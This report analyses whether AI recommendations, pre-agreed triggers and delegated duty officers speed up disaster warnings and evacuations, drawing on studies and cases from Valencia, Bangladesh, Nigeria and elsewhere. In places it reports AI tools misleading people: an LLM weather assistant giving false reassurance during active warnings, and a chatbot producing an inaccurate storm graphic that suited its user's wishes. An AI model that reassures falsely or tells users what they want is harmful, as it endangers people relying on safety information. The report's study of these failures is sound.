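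Mastrianni and colleagues argue that if doctors are penalized for overriding an AI, its recommendations reduce their authority but leave them with all of the responsibility. They want hospitals to specify in writing who is liable before adopting such tools. The same problem could slow down officials who receive a recommendation. One surgeon found it "discomfiting" when the AI disagreed and said it led to "second guessing". A mayor who disagreed with a recorded recommendation might well spend longer preparing a justification than deciding.

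Like officials in a command post, the experts in the experiment made urgent decisions on incomplete information. But each participant decided alone about one patient, and a countdown forced an answer. Time ran out in only eight of the 816 decisions. A mayor usually has no countdown, and can call a lawyer or ask for another forecast. If fear of blame delays orders, it does so by leading officials to postpone decisions in ways this experiment did not allow.

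### Pilots and the order of advice

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots on diversions (decisions to land somewhere other than the planned destination). The pilots worked with no AI, with recommendations, with "continuous support" that helped them follow the situation as it developed, or with both. They accepted continuous support better than recommendations, and when combined with recommendations, it led to faster decisions.

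A diversion is a fairly good stand-in for an evacuation order because it is expensive, it disrupts many people's plans, and the captain has to answer for it. The result suggests that an official who has followed the evidence from the start needs less time to judge a recommendation. But pilots train for diversions and have a deadline set by their fuel, whereas a mayor may never have ordered an evacuation.

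The timing of the advice may also matter. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and others in which people under time pressure responded faster if they saw the AI's recommendation before making an initial decision than if they saw it afterwards. Accuracy was similar in both cases. The participants were non-experts choosing medication.

### What two disaster studies measured

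Two recent studies of AI in disasters report large improvements, but neither measured how long officials take to decide.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a system that combines weather, flood and social data into a risk score. A language model turns the score into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. In a study with 52 participants, the median response time fell from 20.3 minutes with conventional dashboards to 11.7 minutes with Climate RADAR, and the share who took the recommended protective action rose from 42% to 79%.

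This saving counts as movement time in the time budget because it concerns how soon people act on a warning, not how soon an official sends one. It could still help in the gorge town, where the evacuation finished 25 minutes too late even with AI. Saving 8.6 minutes would reduce that delay to about 16 minutes.

Lim also ran a pilot with a city, whose staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the system logged every recommendation with its time, the model version and the data behind it. Lim reports that this increased the staff's trust, which they rated at 4.4 out of 5. This is weak evidence that the log increased trust, since the 52 study participants gave the whole system almost the same score, 4.41. The log also leaves the staff's question open, because it records what the software advised but not who is responsible for the result.

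Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) report in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* that their AI was 38.93% more accurate than human operators. That figure is relative, since the AI was right 88% of the time, which implies about 63% for the humans, a gap of 25 percentage points. Only 12 of the 61 participants were "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief operations, and the rest were volunteers and disaster victims. The stakeholders were right 65% of the time.

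They labelled tweets, satellite images and drone images in a web application, judging, for example, whether a post contained useful information about a disaster or whether a building was destroyed. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label in the dataset, and the AI had been trained on thousands of items with the same kinds of label. Dcruz and colleagues call the tweet labels "noisy".

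This work is much closer to the analysis that reaches a command post than to the decisions people make there. Nobody had to weigh the risk of giving a needless order against the risk of failing to give a necessary one. The study supports using AI to sort images, but it compares an AI working alone with people working alone, so it cannot show whether people decide faster with a recommendation than without one.

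### Fast and wrong

Because of automation bias, a recommendation can speed up a wrong decision as easily as a right one. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) draws on 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and on older research into how people work with machines. The older research suggests that the bias gets worse as systems improve and affects experts as much as novices. Zerilli and colleagues were surprised to find little research on the bias in public administration, so there is less evidence about officials than about machine operators.

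Hurried people seem to stick with what they first saw or thought. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which participants saw an AI's prediction at the start. Those with more time were more likely to adjust far enough from a wrong prediction. In another experiment, by Cao and others, participants decided before seeing the advice, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. A mayor who has not formed a view before the AI recommends waiting may therefore be more easily misled by bad advice than one who has.

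The medical experiment fits this pattern. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave a wrong final answer in 34 of them. In 26 of those 34, they had already chosen that answer before the advice appeared. In two they switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice, and in the other six they chose an answer for the first time after seeing it. The wrong advice can therefore have misled them in at most eight of the 71 decisions, or 11%. This is reassuring about doctors who had usually made up their minds before they saw the advice.

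Designers can force people to make a provisional decision before they see the advice, which reduces overreliance. But this takes time, people tend to dislike it, and it can lead them to reject good advice.

Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence that accountability also helps, because people check a machine's output more carefully when they have to answer for the decision. So the fear of blame that leads an official to delay a needed order may also lead them to catch a bad recommendation. In Britain, the law gives officials another reason to check, because an official who follows an algorithm without thinking may be unlawfully giving up discretion that Parliament gave to that office.

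An AI that gives no recommendation can also mislead people. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) used past US weather alerts to test an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude. Without access to the alerts, the assistant made conditions sound calm in 26 of 69 cases with an active warning. It never denied that a warning existed, and telling it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help. Giving it access to the alerts ended the false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt it then raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases without an alert. The developer's more careful instructions eliminated these false alarms.

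Officials might question such a summary less than they would a recommendation. In the medical experiment, participants worried a good deal about biased recommendations but saw the collected information as fairly objective. Yet a display can also mislead by what it highlights or leaves out.

### When should an AI leave the choice open?

A recommendation is worth giving if the delay it prevents would do more harm than the mistakes it causes. In the gorge town, again with invented numbers, a timely evacuation order saves 20 units when a flood comes. An official who takes two hours to decide finishes the evacuation 25 minutes too late and loses a fifth of that, or 4 units. Over 100 floods, this delay loses 400 units.

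Suppose instead that a recommendation gets the official to decide within an hour, which is early enough, but the AI wrongly recommends waiting in 20 of the 100 floods. If the official always follows the AI, the town gets no order in those 20 floods and loses 20 units each time, also 400 in total. If the official rejects the wrong advice in 10 of them and orders the evacuation after the usual two hours, the total loss falls to 240.

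So if an official follows all advice, a recommendation helps when the share of disasters the AI misses is smaller than the share of avoidable loss that a slow decision would fail to prevent. For a hurricane five days away, the second share is close to zero, so leaving the decision to the official does almost no harm. In a wind-driven fire, it may be close to one, so even a mediocre recommendation could save lives. This comparison does not account for needless orders.

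| | Leaving the choice open should help | Recommending should help |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A distant hurricane, with another forecast due in six hours | A flash flood with minutes left to act |
| Evidence | Missing readings, or conditions unlike the training data | A satellite image of fire already above the houses |
| Action | Moving frail residents, where people disagree about which risk to take | Closing a riverside path, which is cheap and easy to reverse |

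One surgeon in the medical experiment objected that many such decisions are "based on values and not data". More data can improve estimates of how many nursing home residents would die on the road and how many in a flood, but it can't determine how much risk residents and their families are willing to accept.

In many emergencies, time is short and the evidence is poor, as in the Eaton fire. It may then be sensible for an AI to recommend some actions and leave others open. For example, it could recommend warning nearby zones and calling up bus drivers, but give the official only facts and options on a full evacuation.

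Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that an AI could also help people decide whether to wait, by estimating how likely the next piece of information is to change the advice, how long it will take to arrive and how much worse things could get in the meantime. In the gorge town, the order has to go out by minute 105. At minute 80, a display might show an official who wants to wait that the next forecast is due in 20 minutes, has a one in ten chance of changing the advice, and would leave five minutes to give the order.

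### Saving time without a recommendation

AI can also shorten the work around a decision while leaving the choice to the official. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes software that filters and categorises disaster reports to help emergency staff find what they need. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed wanted it to start with routine jobs such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

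AI that only sorts reports can also make mistakes. In January 2026 an app that summarises emergency radio traffic sent people in Frederick, Colorado, an alert that firefighters were fighting a fire downtown. The local fire service said the app had misinterpreted a training exercise, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026). Someone in a command post would still have to check the most important reports.

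Drafting alerts attracts more interest than any other use. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is probably already widespread. Many emergency managers write in jargon and leave out things the public needs to know. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an invented example of an alert about a train leaking ammonia. The alert tells people to "initiate SIP protocols", which a language model could translate in seconds to "stay indoors".

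A chatbot can also write a clear message that is wrong. Bittle reports that after Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where dangerous winds might strike. The manager wanted local people to focus on the risk, but the graphic was inaccurate. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, said of the chatbot, "It did what he wanted it to do." A tool that tends to produce what its user wants is a poor check on that user's assumptions, so someone with relevant expertise should approve both the facts and the advice in a draft.

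Officials can get some of the same help without generative AI. *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025) describes the Message Design Dashboard, which researchers at the University at Albany built for the US federal emergency agency. It uses a series of prompts to help the writer include content that research has found gets people to act sooner. The official still decides whether to send the alert.

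Software that maps zones could have saved time at Altadena, where choosing the zones and sending the alerts took 67 minutes. If it had halved that time by drawing possible zones around the fire and filling in the alerts, the alerts would have gone out before 3 a.m.

**A running count of the time left** would show the lead time minus the time needed to send the alert and get people out. In the gorge town it would start at 105 minutes. It would give no advice, but it would make clear that waiting is a choice. The count should show a range, because nobody knows exactly when the water will arrive or how fast people will leave. It could also overstate the time left if it misses a gauge reading.

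None of these tools makes officials decide. In Valencia, staff had a finished text for 93 minutes before the alert went out. The tools can also influence the decision, because an official who sees only a finished evacuation order may take it as a recommendation. A system meant to leave the choice open should therefore draft a message for every option, including one that tells people why they can stay at home.

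### The missing trial

Domfeh and Dancy conclude in their review that AI support can speed up disaster decisions, but the time saved could come entirely from faster analysis rather than from a recommendation. Wernstedt and colleagues surveyed emergency managers and varied how forecasts presented risk, but not whether an AI recommended an action. The Kentucky bail study isolated the effect of a recommendation on what judges decided, but not on how quickly they decided.

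To test whether officials decide more slowly when AI does not recommend an action, researchers would need mayors, county officials and emergency managers to take part in realistic exercises. They would assign the participants at random to three groups.

| Group | What the officials get |
|---|---|
| Forecast | The AI's forecast and maps |
| Options | The same, plus drafted alerts, possible zones and the time left |
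| Recommendation | Everything the options group gets, plus one recommended action |

Comparing the first two groups would show how much time the preparatory work saves, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding a recommendation. Within each group, half the officials would learn at the start that former journalists and lawyers would question them afterwards in a mock inquiry. If fear of blame causes delay, those officials should take longer to decide, and a recommendation might help them more than it helps the others.

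The exercise should let officials delay. It would last several hours without a countdown, and officials would have other work to do, colleagues to consult and new forecasts to wait for. The flood would come in only some scenarios. The AI would sometimes overstate the risk and sometimes understate it, because if its advice were always right, the trial would reward officials for approving it without reading it.

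The main measure would be decision time. Some officials would never give an order, so averaging the times of those who did would be misleading. Researchers should instead compare the share of each group that had given the order by each minute. They should also count how often officials failed to give a needed order or gave a needless one, because deciding quickly does not help if the decisions are bad. Finally, they should record whether officials used the waiting time to prepare.

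Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If decision times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, it would need about 112 officials in each of three groups, or 336 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute difference between any two groups. That is nearly ten times as many participants as in the medical experiment. Testing whether a recommendation saves 15 minutes more for officials who face an inquiry than for those who don't would take about four times as many officials. Having each official work through several scenarios would reduce these numbers.

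A state introducing new warning software could also study real orders by switching on the software's recommendations in randomly chosen counties first and logging when each forecast arrived and each order went out. Evacuations are too rare to give a quick answer, so the state could begin with frequent, minor decisions such as closing riverside paths and calling in staff.

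## Can officials decide in advance what a forecast will set off?

Officials could make some of these decisions months before an emergency, when there is time to argue. They would agree on a trigger, a condition that sets off a stated action when a measurement or forecast meets it. Aid agencies already release millions of dollars this way before floods and storms, and several earthquake warning systems alert the public without anyone approving each message. Evacuation orders are harder to decide in advance, and the triggers planners have proposed for them mostly set when an official should decide, rather than setting off the evacuation itself.

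### How a trigger works

When aid agencies use a trigger to help people before a disaster, they call it "anticipatory action". Its biggest funder is the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). By May 2026, CERF had committed $133.2 million to 24 climate-related plans in 20 countries, according to its *Climate Action Account* (2026). Each plan has a trigger, a list of agreed activities, money set aside to pay for them, and a way of learning from the results (CERF, 2025). The plans are meant for disasters of a severity seen about once every three to five years.

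One of the first plans covered river floods in Bangladesh in 2020. The details below come from *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) and the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

| Step | Bangladesh, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Choose the action | The UN's World Food Programme would send poor households enough money by phone for about two weeks' food |
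| Choose the forecast and threshold | Get ready if, ten days ahead, there is more than a 50% chance of a flow seen once in five years. Pay if, five days ahead, forecasters expect water 0.85 metres above the official danger level |
| Agree the money and staff | Heads of UN agencies endorsed the plan on 25 June, and the UN's emergency relief coordinator approved it the next day |
| Activate | The river forecast met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. Payments began on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak |
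| Review | Researchers surveyed households about three months later |

When the first condition was met, money went to the agencies automatically, and staff began phoning households to check their details. They reached 38,000 of the 40,000 households they targeted and eventually paid 23,434. Some households got the money only after the flood peaked, but in the previous year's flood CERF's cash had arrived 100 days after the peak. Nobody had to decide on 11 July whether the forecast was bad enough, because the coordinator had settled that 15 days earlier.

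A trigger can also use a measurement instead of a forecast. Lolk Larsen (2026), in *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise*, describes one based on the observed level of the Niger River in the capital, Niamey. It released $5 million in January 2026. A measurement is usually more reliable than a forecast, but it tends to come later.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a river floods in 10 of 200 weeks. A trigger fires before 8 of the floods and in 12 weeks without a flood. Each time it fires, the town takes an action that costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 5 units if a flood comes. The 20 actions cost 20 units and avert losses of 40, so the town gains 20 units, even though most of the actions are unnecessary.

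The middle row of this table shows that trigger, and the other two rows show what a lower or higher threshold might do. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Floods caught | Needless actions | Cost | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 31 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Middle | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| High | 5 | 2 | 7 | 25 | 18 |

An official who feared criticism for acting needlessly would prefer the high threshold. It costs the town only 2 units overall, but leaves people without help in half the floods.

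Ten floods are too few to measure a trigger's accuracy well, but the middle trigger would still break even if it caught only three of them, with the same 12 needless actions. Its net gain is more sensitive to delay, and would halve from 20 to 10 if the action came too late to help in two of the eight floods it caught.

Real thresholds are harder to choose. On the day of the Valencia flood, the river authority reported a flow of 264 cubic metres a second in the Poyo ravine at 12:07, and then a fall to 28.7 by 16:13. An alert set to go out at 250 would have warned people at midday and looked like a mistake by mid-afternoon. An alert set at 1,000 could have gone out on the 18:43 reading, 88 minutes before the actual alert but after the water had burst the banks in Torrent.

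Specialists use the term "basis risk" for the mismatch between a trigger and the harm that follows, including when a flood comes without a trigger or a trigger is met but no flood follows. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) argue that managing this risk requires careful testing of forecasts, but that people's trust in a system also depends on local input and accountable processes. Planners can reduce the mismatch by setting triggers for smaller areas. CERF's plan for the Philippines has separate triggers for three regions, so that money can go to the areas in a typhoon's path.

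### One hurricane in three countries

Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, allows a rare comparison between places with and without a trigger. CERF had plans for tropical cyclones in Haiti and Cuba but not in Jamaica. Haiti's trigger released $4 million on 21 October. Cuba's released the same amount on 24 October, within four minutes of the forecast meeting its conditions and five days before the storm came ashore.

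On 23 October, UN analysts warned that Melissa would be a historic storm for Jamaica. Because of the warning, CERF put Jamaica on a watchlist. Melissa struck on 28 October as the strongest hurricane ever recorded on the island. CERF sent $4 million only afterwards, but says the watchlisting saved several days.

The fund had five days' notice of a disaster in Jamaica but still paid late because it had made no agreement there beforehand. A better forecast would hardly have helped. There is no suggestion that anyone feared blame, since the delay followed from how the fund works. The comparison covers only this fund's money, not how well Jamaica's own government prepared.

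Haiti's trigger relied partly on the official track forecast from the US National Hurricane Center, which now blends DeepMind's model into some of its guidance. Better AI can therefore improve a trigger like this without anyone making a new decision. But someone should check from time to time that the threshold still suits the forecasts.

### Cash before the flood in Kogi State

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor people, used AI flood forecasts to trigger cash payments in Kogi State, Nigeria, in 2024. Most of the work came before the flood, according to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). In May the charity chose six wards, containing 53 communities, using Google's flood history, wealth data and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency. In two weeks 38,000 people signed up by phone, but only 18,000 of them said they lived in those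 wards. Staff asked callers for details such as the name of a local clan leader, then visited in person and confirmed about 4,600 people as eligible.

The trigger was a forecast that 20% of a community's area would flood. A specialist firm, JBA, turned Google's river forecasts into flood maps, and residents reported water levels every day. GiveDirectly believes the residents helped it catch early floods that the AI alone might have missed.

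GiveDirectly paid $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. It paused payments in two wards to sort out identity problems, and another 1,400 people got their money on 24 October, three days after the peak. The summary of its report lists all 4,600 payments as made before the peak, but by the report's own dates about 30% came after it.

Recipients told GiveDirectly that they had built bamboo rafts for their crops and belongings and moved children and older relatives to higher ground, which are sensible uses of early money. The early payment's effect on income and food shortages is harder to judge. Typical weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and the share of people facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. But the charity reports no comparison group, and recipients got a second payment of $210 after the water receded. Their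 incomes might also have recovered without any help.

It is also unclear how much the AI added. The charity had picked some of the most flood-prone places in the state, and all 53 communities flooded. The earliest payments went out more than seven weeks before the flooding peaked. Paying on a fixed date in September might have worked nearly as well that year, though it would have wasted money in a dry year.

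### Does it help to pay early?

Randomised trials give better evidence. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, studied World Food Programme payments in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Some villages, chosen at random, got cash within days of the flood's peak, and the others got the same amount a month or more after it. In surveys before the second group's payment, households with early cash scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet. They also scored 0.10 standard deviations lower on anxiety and depression and 0.18 higher on life satisfaction. After the second group was paid, the two groups' results were about the same.

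Early payment therefore had a modest benefit, sparing people several hard weeks without leaving them worse off later.

A larger payment seems to let people do more. In the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023), 725 households in north-east Nigeria got $400 in July 2022, before the flood, and another 725 got the same amount in November. The first group took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and evacuating, and invested more in livestock and farm equipment. By December the two groups had similar food security, but by then both had received the money.

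The evidence from Bangladesh's 2020 payments is weaker because the evaluation was not a randomised trial. Pople and colleagues compared households that got the cash with households on the same lists that didn't, mainly because the latter had no working account with the payment company. Recipients were more likely to evacuate relatives and animals, and 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. Because the study compared cash with no cash, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The payment may also have served as a warning.

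Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, a review of such studies, concludes that small payments before moderate floods are best seen as ordinary aid that arrives sooner. Larger sums before severe shocks can protect animals and homes, if people can do something useful in the time available.

A flood came in all three evaluations, so none of them shows what a needless payment costs. Christian and colleagues point out that a poor forecast could send money to the wrong places, but their trial did not test this.

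### Where the trigger fired and action still stalled

The Red Cross has reported several such cases. *Pilot phase Review* (2025), by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes one from Pakistan that year. The Pakistan Red Crescent had written a new flood plan, which passed its technical review in August. On 29 and 31 August, conditions on the Chenab and Indus rivers met the plan's triggers, but the federation's emergency fund could not pay because one of its managers had not yet given final approval. The German Red Cross and Germany's foreign ministry paid instead. The manager approved the plan at the end of September.

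Here the delay was in adopting the plan, not in acting on it. Full plans take an average of 191 days from submission to approval, and the federation's "simplified" ones take 205. For most of that time, the simplified drafts are with the national societies for revision.

In other cases the money moved slowly:

- In Djibouti, the forecast met the trigger on 14 November 2023. The federation's money arrived eight days later, so the national society began work with its own. The expected flood peak never came.
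- In Nepal, the forecast met the trigger on 8 October 2022 and the river peaked the next day. The first households in the trial got their cash on 11 October.
- In Bangladesh, payments began on 4 July 2024, two days before the peak. Christian and colleagues give both 18 June and 4 July as the date of the trigger, so the payments took either 16 days or less than one.

The process can go faster. In Greece, the Red Cross activated a heatwave plan on 8 June 2024, the federation approved it the same day, and help began on 10 June.

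No one has reported that an official in these cases held back for fear of criticism. Approvals, bank transfers and identity checks caused the delays, and a trigger doesn't speed up those steps unless someone has prepared them in advance too. Bangladesh has tried to prepare them. According to the Feinstein International Center, a working group of ministries, UN agencies and charities there has met regularly since 2021 to agree who does what when a trigger fires.

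Plans can also lapse before anyone needs them, and many have ended with the project that paid for them. CARE cites a survey of Asia and the Pacific in which only 38% of plans had been triggered in recent years. The lapses are a bigger problem than the low figure, since a plan for a one-in-four-year flood should stay unused in most years.

### Lines on the map for wildfires

Few people mind getting money for a flood that never comes, but a needless evacuation can kill people. Success with early payments is therefore weak evidence that triggers would work for evacuation orders. Wildfire planners have gone furthest in trying to use triggers for evacuations.

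Maranghides and Link (2025), in *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, set out a method for the US standards agency, NIST. It is meant for towns of up to about 30,000 people. Planners draw "decision zones" around the town beforehand, and the main line lies at this distance:

distance = speed of the fire × time needed to evacuate

If the fire could travel at 4 miles an hour and the town needs two hours, the line is 8 miles from town. The green zone is outside the line, where a fire leaves enough time for everyone to go. In the red zone, inside the line, some people may not get out before the fire arrives. Some towns also need a purple zone close to the edge, where a fire would threaten only a few neighbourhoods. People who need longer to leave should go before the fire reaches the line.

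The time in this formula includes detecting the fire, deciding and sending the alert, so a slower decision requires a line further out. At 4 miles an hour, an official who takes an hour to decide needs a line 3.7 miles further out than one who takes five minutes. But a more distant fire is more likely to miss the town, because a small change in direction can carry it past. A town with a slow official must therefore accept more needless evacuations to be equally safe. Deciding in advance could reduce both needless and missed evacuation orders.

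The method cannot get everyone out in time when a fire starts too close to a town, as the 2018 Camp Fire in California did. That fire killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise. It covered the 7 miles to the town in about an hour and a half, but the evacuation took at least four hours. At that speed, the trigger line would have had to be more than 18 miles from the town, well beyond where the fire started. Maranghides and Link therefore want towns to prepare refuges as well, such as large car parks or cleared meadows, for people who cannot leave.

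When a fire that crews cannot contain reaches the line, the guidance says that a full evacuation "should be considered", and the incident commander typically decides. An official could still hesitate. There is no known published case of a fire crossing such a line and the order stalling, but these lines may have had little use so far. According to Anticipation Hub, the Red Cross first activated an early-action plan for wildfires only in January 2026, in Chile.

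A line also works only if somebody knows where the fire is. At Altadena, commanders did not have the satellite maps that showed the fire above Rubio Canyon, so the fire could have crossed a line there without their knowing. Software that compared each new map with the line and called the command post would have been more useful than the line alone.

### Earthquake alerts

Officials gave up deciding on each earthquake alert because there is no time. Japan's weather agency has sent automatic public warnings since 2007, and the US Geological Survey runs a similar system, ShakeAlert, in California, Oregon and Washington. Both rely on networks of seismometers, while Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. Matias and Brandt explain that Google's system detects the first, weaker waves of an earthquake, estimates the earthquake's location and size within seconds, and sends alerts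 before the more destructive waves arrive.

An earthquake's destructive waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a town 100 kilometres away after about 29 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, people have about 19 seconds to get under a table. A duty officer who spent 20 seconds reading the screen would use up all of that time.

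Officials can also accept automatic warnings more easily when a false alarm does little harm. In August 2013 a faulty reading led the Japan Meteorological Agency to warn of a major earthquake near Osaka that did not happen. Trains stopped and the agency apologised, but the warnings stayed automatic. Officials would probably have been much less willing to automate an order that sent millions of people onto the roads.

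An automatic alert can still fail badly. On 6 February 2023 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. Google's system detected it but estimated the magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. The BBC reported in 2025 that Google had sent only 469 of its strongest alerts, which sound even on a silenced phone. About half a million people got a milder notice, which would have woken few people at 4 a.m. Google's researchers later reran the event with improved software, which would have sent the strongest alert to 10 million phones.

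More testing on very large earthquakes might have prevented this failure. A human check would not have, because nobody could have corrected the estimate in time. People who rely on an automatic warning also need someone other than its operator to check how it performed. According to the BBC, Google said in 2023 that the system had performed well, and its researchers published the details of the failure two years later.

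### What if the danger is one that nobody planned for?

A trigger covers only the dangers its designers thought of. When severe floods hit Pakistan in 2025, the Red Crescent also had an older plan in force for the Kabul River. That plan did not activate, partly because the worst local damage came from flash floods outside the area it covered.

The plan may still be useful if officials are free to act without the trigger. Cyclone Remal, which struck Bangladesh in 2024, did not meet the conditions in CERF's cyclone plan. Aid agencies adapted the projects they had already prepared, and CERF paid out $7.5 million in about half the usual time, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*. The IFRC review recommends that plans state who may activate them when the formal trigger has not been met, and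 on what information.

Without such a rule, a trigger could make delay worse, because an official who fears blame could wait for the figure to be reached. Other people may also interfere with what a trigger measures. In Colombia, a Red Cross plan for people fleeing armed conflict depends partly on official documents, which sometimes come late or not at all because of pressure from armed groups.

### Overriding a trigger

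Officials may also refuse to act when a trigger fires. Sometimes they should, for example if they know that a gauge has broken. But overriding triggers is worthwhile only if officials can tell needless actions from correct ones well enough. In the invented example, rejecting a needless action saves 1 unit, while rejecting a correct one loses a net 4. To do more good than harm, an official must reject more than four needless actions for every correct one. An official who rejected all 12 needless actions but also four of the eight correct ones would save 12 units and lose 16.

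How easily officials can override a plan made in advance depends on its design. CERF's money is released through what CERF calls an "automated allocation process", while NIST's line only prompts a commander to consider an order. A veto window falls between the two, because the action goes ahead unless an official stops it within a fixed period.

### Who is blamed for the threshold?

A trigger is one of the policy strategies that Hood described, but here it could serve the public. Like an AI's recommendation, it might partly protect an official from blame for a needless order and make inaction harder to defend. In the action-threshold model, if an agreed trigger cut the blame for a needless order to a quarter, the threshold would fall from 33% to 11% for an official with a tenth of the blame for a missed one. The size of that cut is invented, and no study described here has measured whether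 triggers change blame.

Some of the blame would probably shift to whoever chooses the threshold. That person could set it too high, as a fearful official would. In the earlier table, the high threshold cuts needless actions from 12 to 2, and few people would notice the small overall loss. The people who pay may want something else, since Thompson and Gibbins note that financial and operational staff have different priorities.

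Still, the person who sets a threshold is better placed than an official facing one flood at night. They can look at many past floods together, ask residents how a needless evacuation would harm them, and take advice without using up lead time. They can also publish the expected errors. If a town has read beforehand that 12 of every 20 actions will probably prove needless, a needless one is easier to defend, and critics can object to the threshold while there is still time to change it. This works only if a named official signs the threshold. If an anonymous committee sets it, each member again bears little of the blame, and nobody has much reason to correct a threshold that is too high.

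## Who should be able to give the order, and should it go out unless someone stops it?

Even carefully set triggers will miss some floods and fires, and somebody will then have to decide during the emergency. Two designs could speed up that decision. In one, a named duty officer with direct information about the emergency can give the order without waiting for a mayor or minister. In the other, staff or software prepare an order, and it goes out after a short delay unless an official vetoes it.

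### Power close to the facts

Some people well below the rank of mayor can already warn the public. In the United States, National Weather Service forecasters send flash flood warnings straight to phones, without needing a county official to act. On the night of the Kerr County flood, they sent three between 1:14 and 4:03 a.m. and several more later, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Some of these warnings included instructions to move to higher ground immediately.

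Spain's weather agency, AEMET, does not send alerts to people's phones, as El Periódico de Ceuta points out. If it had the power to do so, as American forecasters do, it could have sent its red warning to phones across Valencia at 9:43 a.m., more than ten hours before the region's alert. That would have helped some people, but the warning would have been about rain, and most of the victims died where no rain had fallen. Forecasters also know little about which bridges are open or which nursing homes have no bus, so their power to act alone suits warnings better than evacuation orders.

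In Valencia, Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, may have been the person best placed to send a more specific message. He proposed an alert at about 17:40, and if he could have sent it himself, it might have gone out two and a half hours earlier than it did. Testimony in Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA* suggests that it might also have reached the right people. The witness said the committee's first idea was to tell residents below the Forata dam and in L'Horta Sud, the district just south of the city, to move to higher floors. The Poyo flooded several towns in that district.

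But an officer who acts alone loses the benefit of other people's objections. The fire chief thought Suárez's first draft could cause a stampede. He was probably wrong about which message was safer, but an objection on another night might be right. A duty officer could keep some of this benefit by consulting one or two specialists, with a fixed limit of a few minutes.

### Deputies, time limits and blame

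A duty officer is useful only if someone answers the phone. Suppose the officer and two deputies each miss one call in ten. If their reasons for missing calls were unrelated, all three would miss the same call one time in 1,000. In Kerr County the reasons were related, because the flood came at night, when most people are asleep. A rota that keeps one person awake is therefore much safer than a list of three names.

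A time limit would keep the larger decision with elected officials. A duty officer's evacuation order might lapse after 12 hours unless the mayor renewed it. A deputy should be able to renew it once, so that it doesn't lapse during a flood because the mayor can't be reached. Texas law similarly ends a mayor's or county judge's disaster declaration after seven days unless the local governing body agrees to extend it.

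The limit does little to reduce the harm an evacuation causes in its first hours, when roads fill and staff start moving frail patients. A council could therefore let the duty officer evacuate streets but not hospitals.

Naming one officer should also reduce the incentive to wait. If only one officer can give the order, that officer bears all the blame for failing to give it when it was needed. In the action-threshold model, bearing all the blame instead of a tenth of it lowers the threshold from 33% to 4.8%. A junior officer may fear blame for a needless order more than a mayor does, but that blame would have to be ten times as large to bring the threshold back to 33%.

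Elected officials could also use delegation to protect themselves from blame. If the mayor writes a vague rule, cuts the budget and leaves the duty officer to answer for the result, the officer is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Plans can also take the power to send warnings away from the emergencies agency at the wrong moment, as Valencia's did when the emergency reached level 2 and the decision went back to the minister. Bigger emergencies call for more disruptive orders, which is a reason to give the minister control, but the minister could take over evacuations and still leave the agency free to send warnings.

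### What Spain, Texas and Los Angeles have changed

Spain's government approved new directives for flood and severe-weather plans in April 2026. They do more to improve the information that reaches the person in charge than to change who that person is. Under the flood directive (BOE, 2026), river authorities and regional civil protection agencies agree on where to measure rivers and which readings should prompt a warning. They must also stay in continuous contact until the flood is over. If they do, there should be no repeat of the two and a half hours in which the river authority sent no email about the Poyo's flow.

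Regional authorities still declare the alert, and a single plan director still decides how to protect the public. The director may appoint a separate emergency director, but that person mainly runs operations on the ground. The severe-weather directive, in BOE's *Resolución de 23 de abril de 2026, de la Subsecretaría* (2026), also leaves public alerts to civil protection authorities and names ES-Alert as one of the main channels. The flood directive now lists confining people to upper floors among the possible protective measures, which may spare the next minister some of the legal doubts that Salomé Pradas raised and could speed up the decision.

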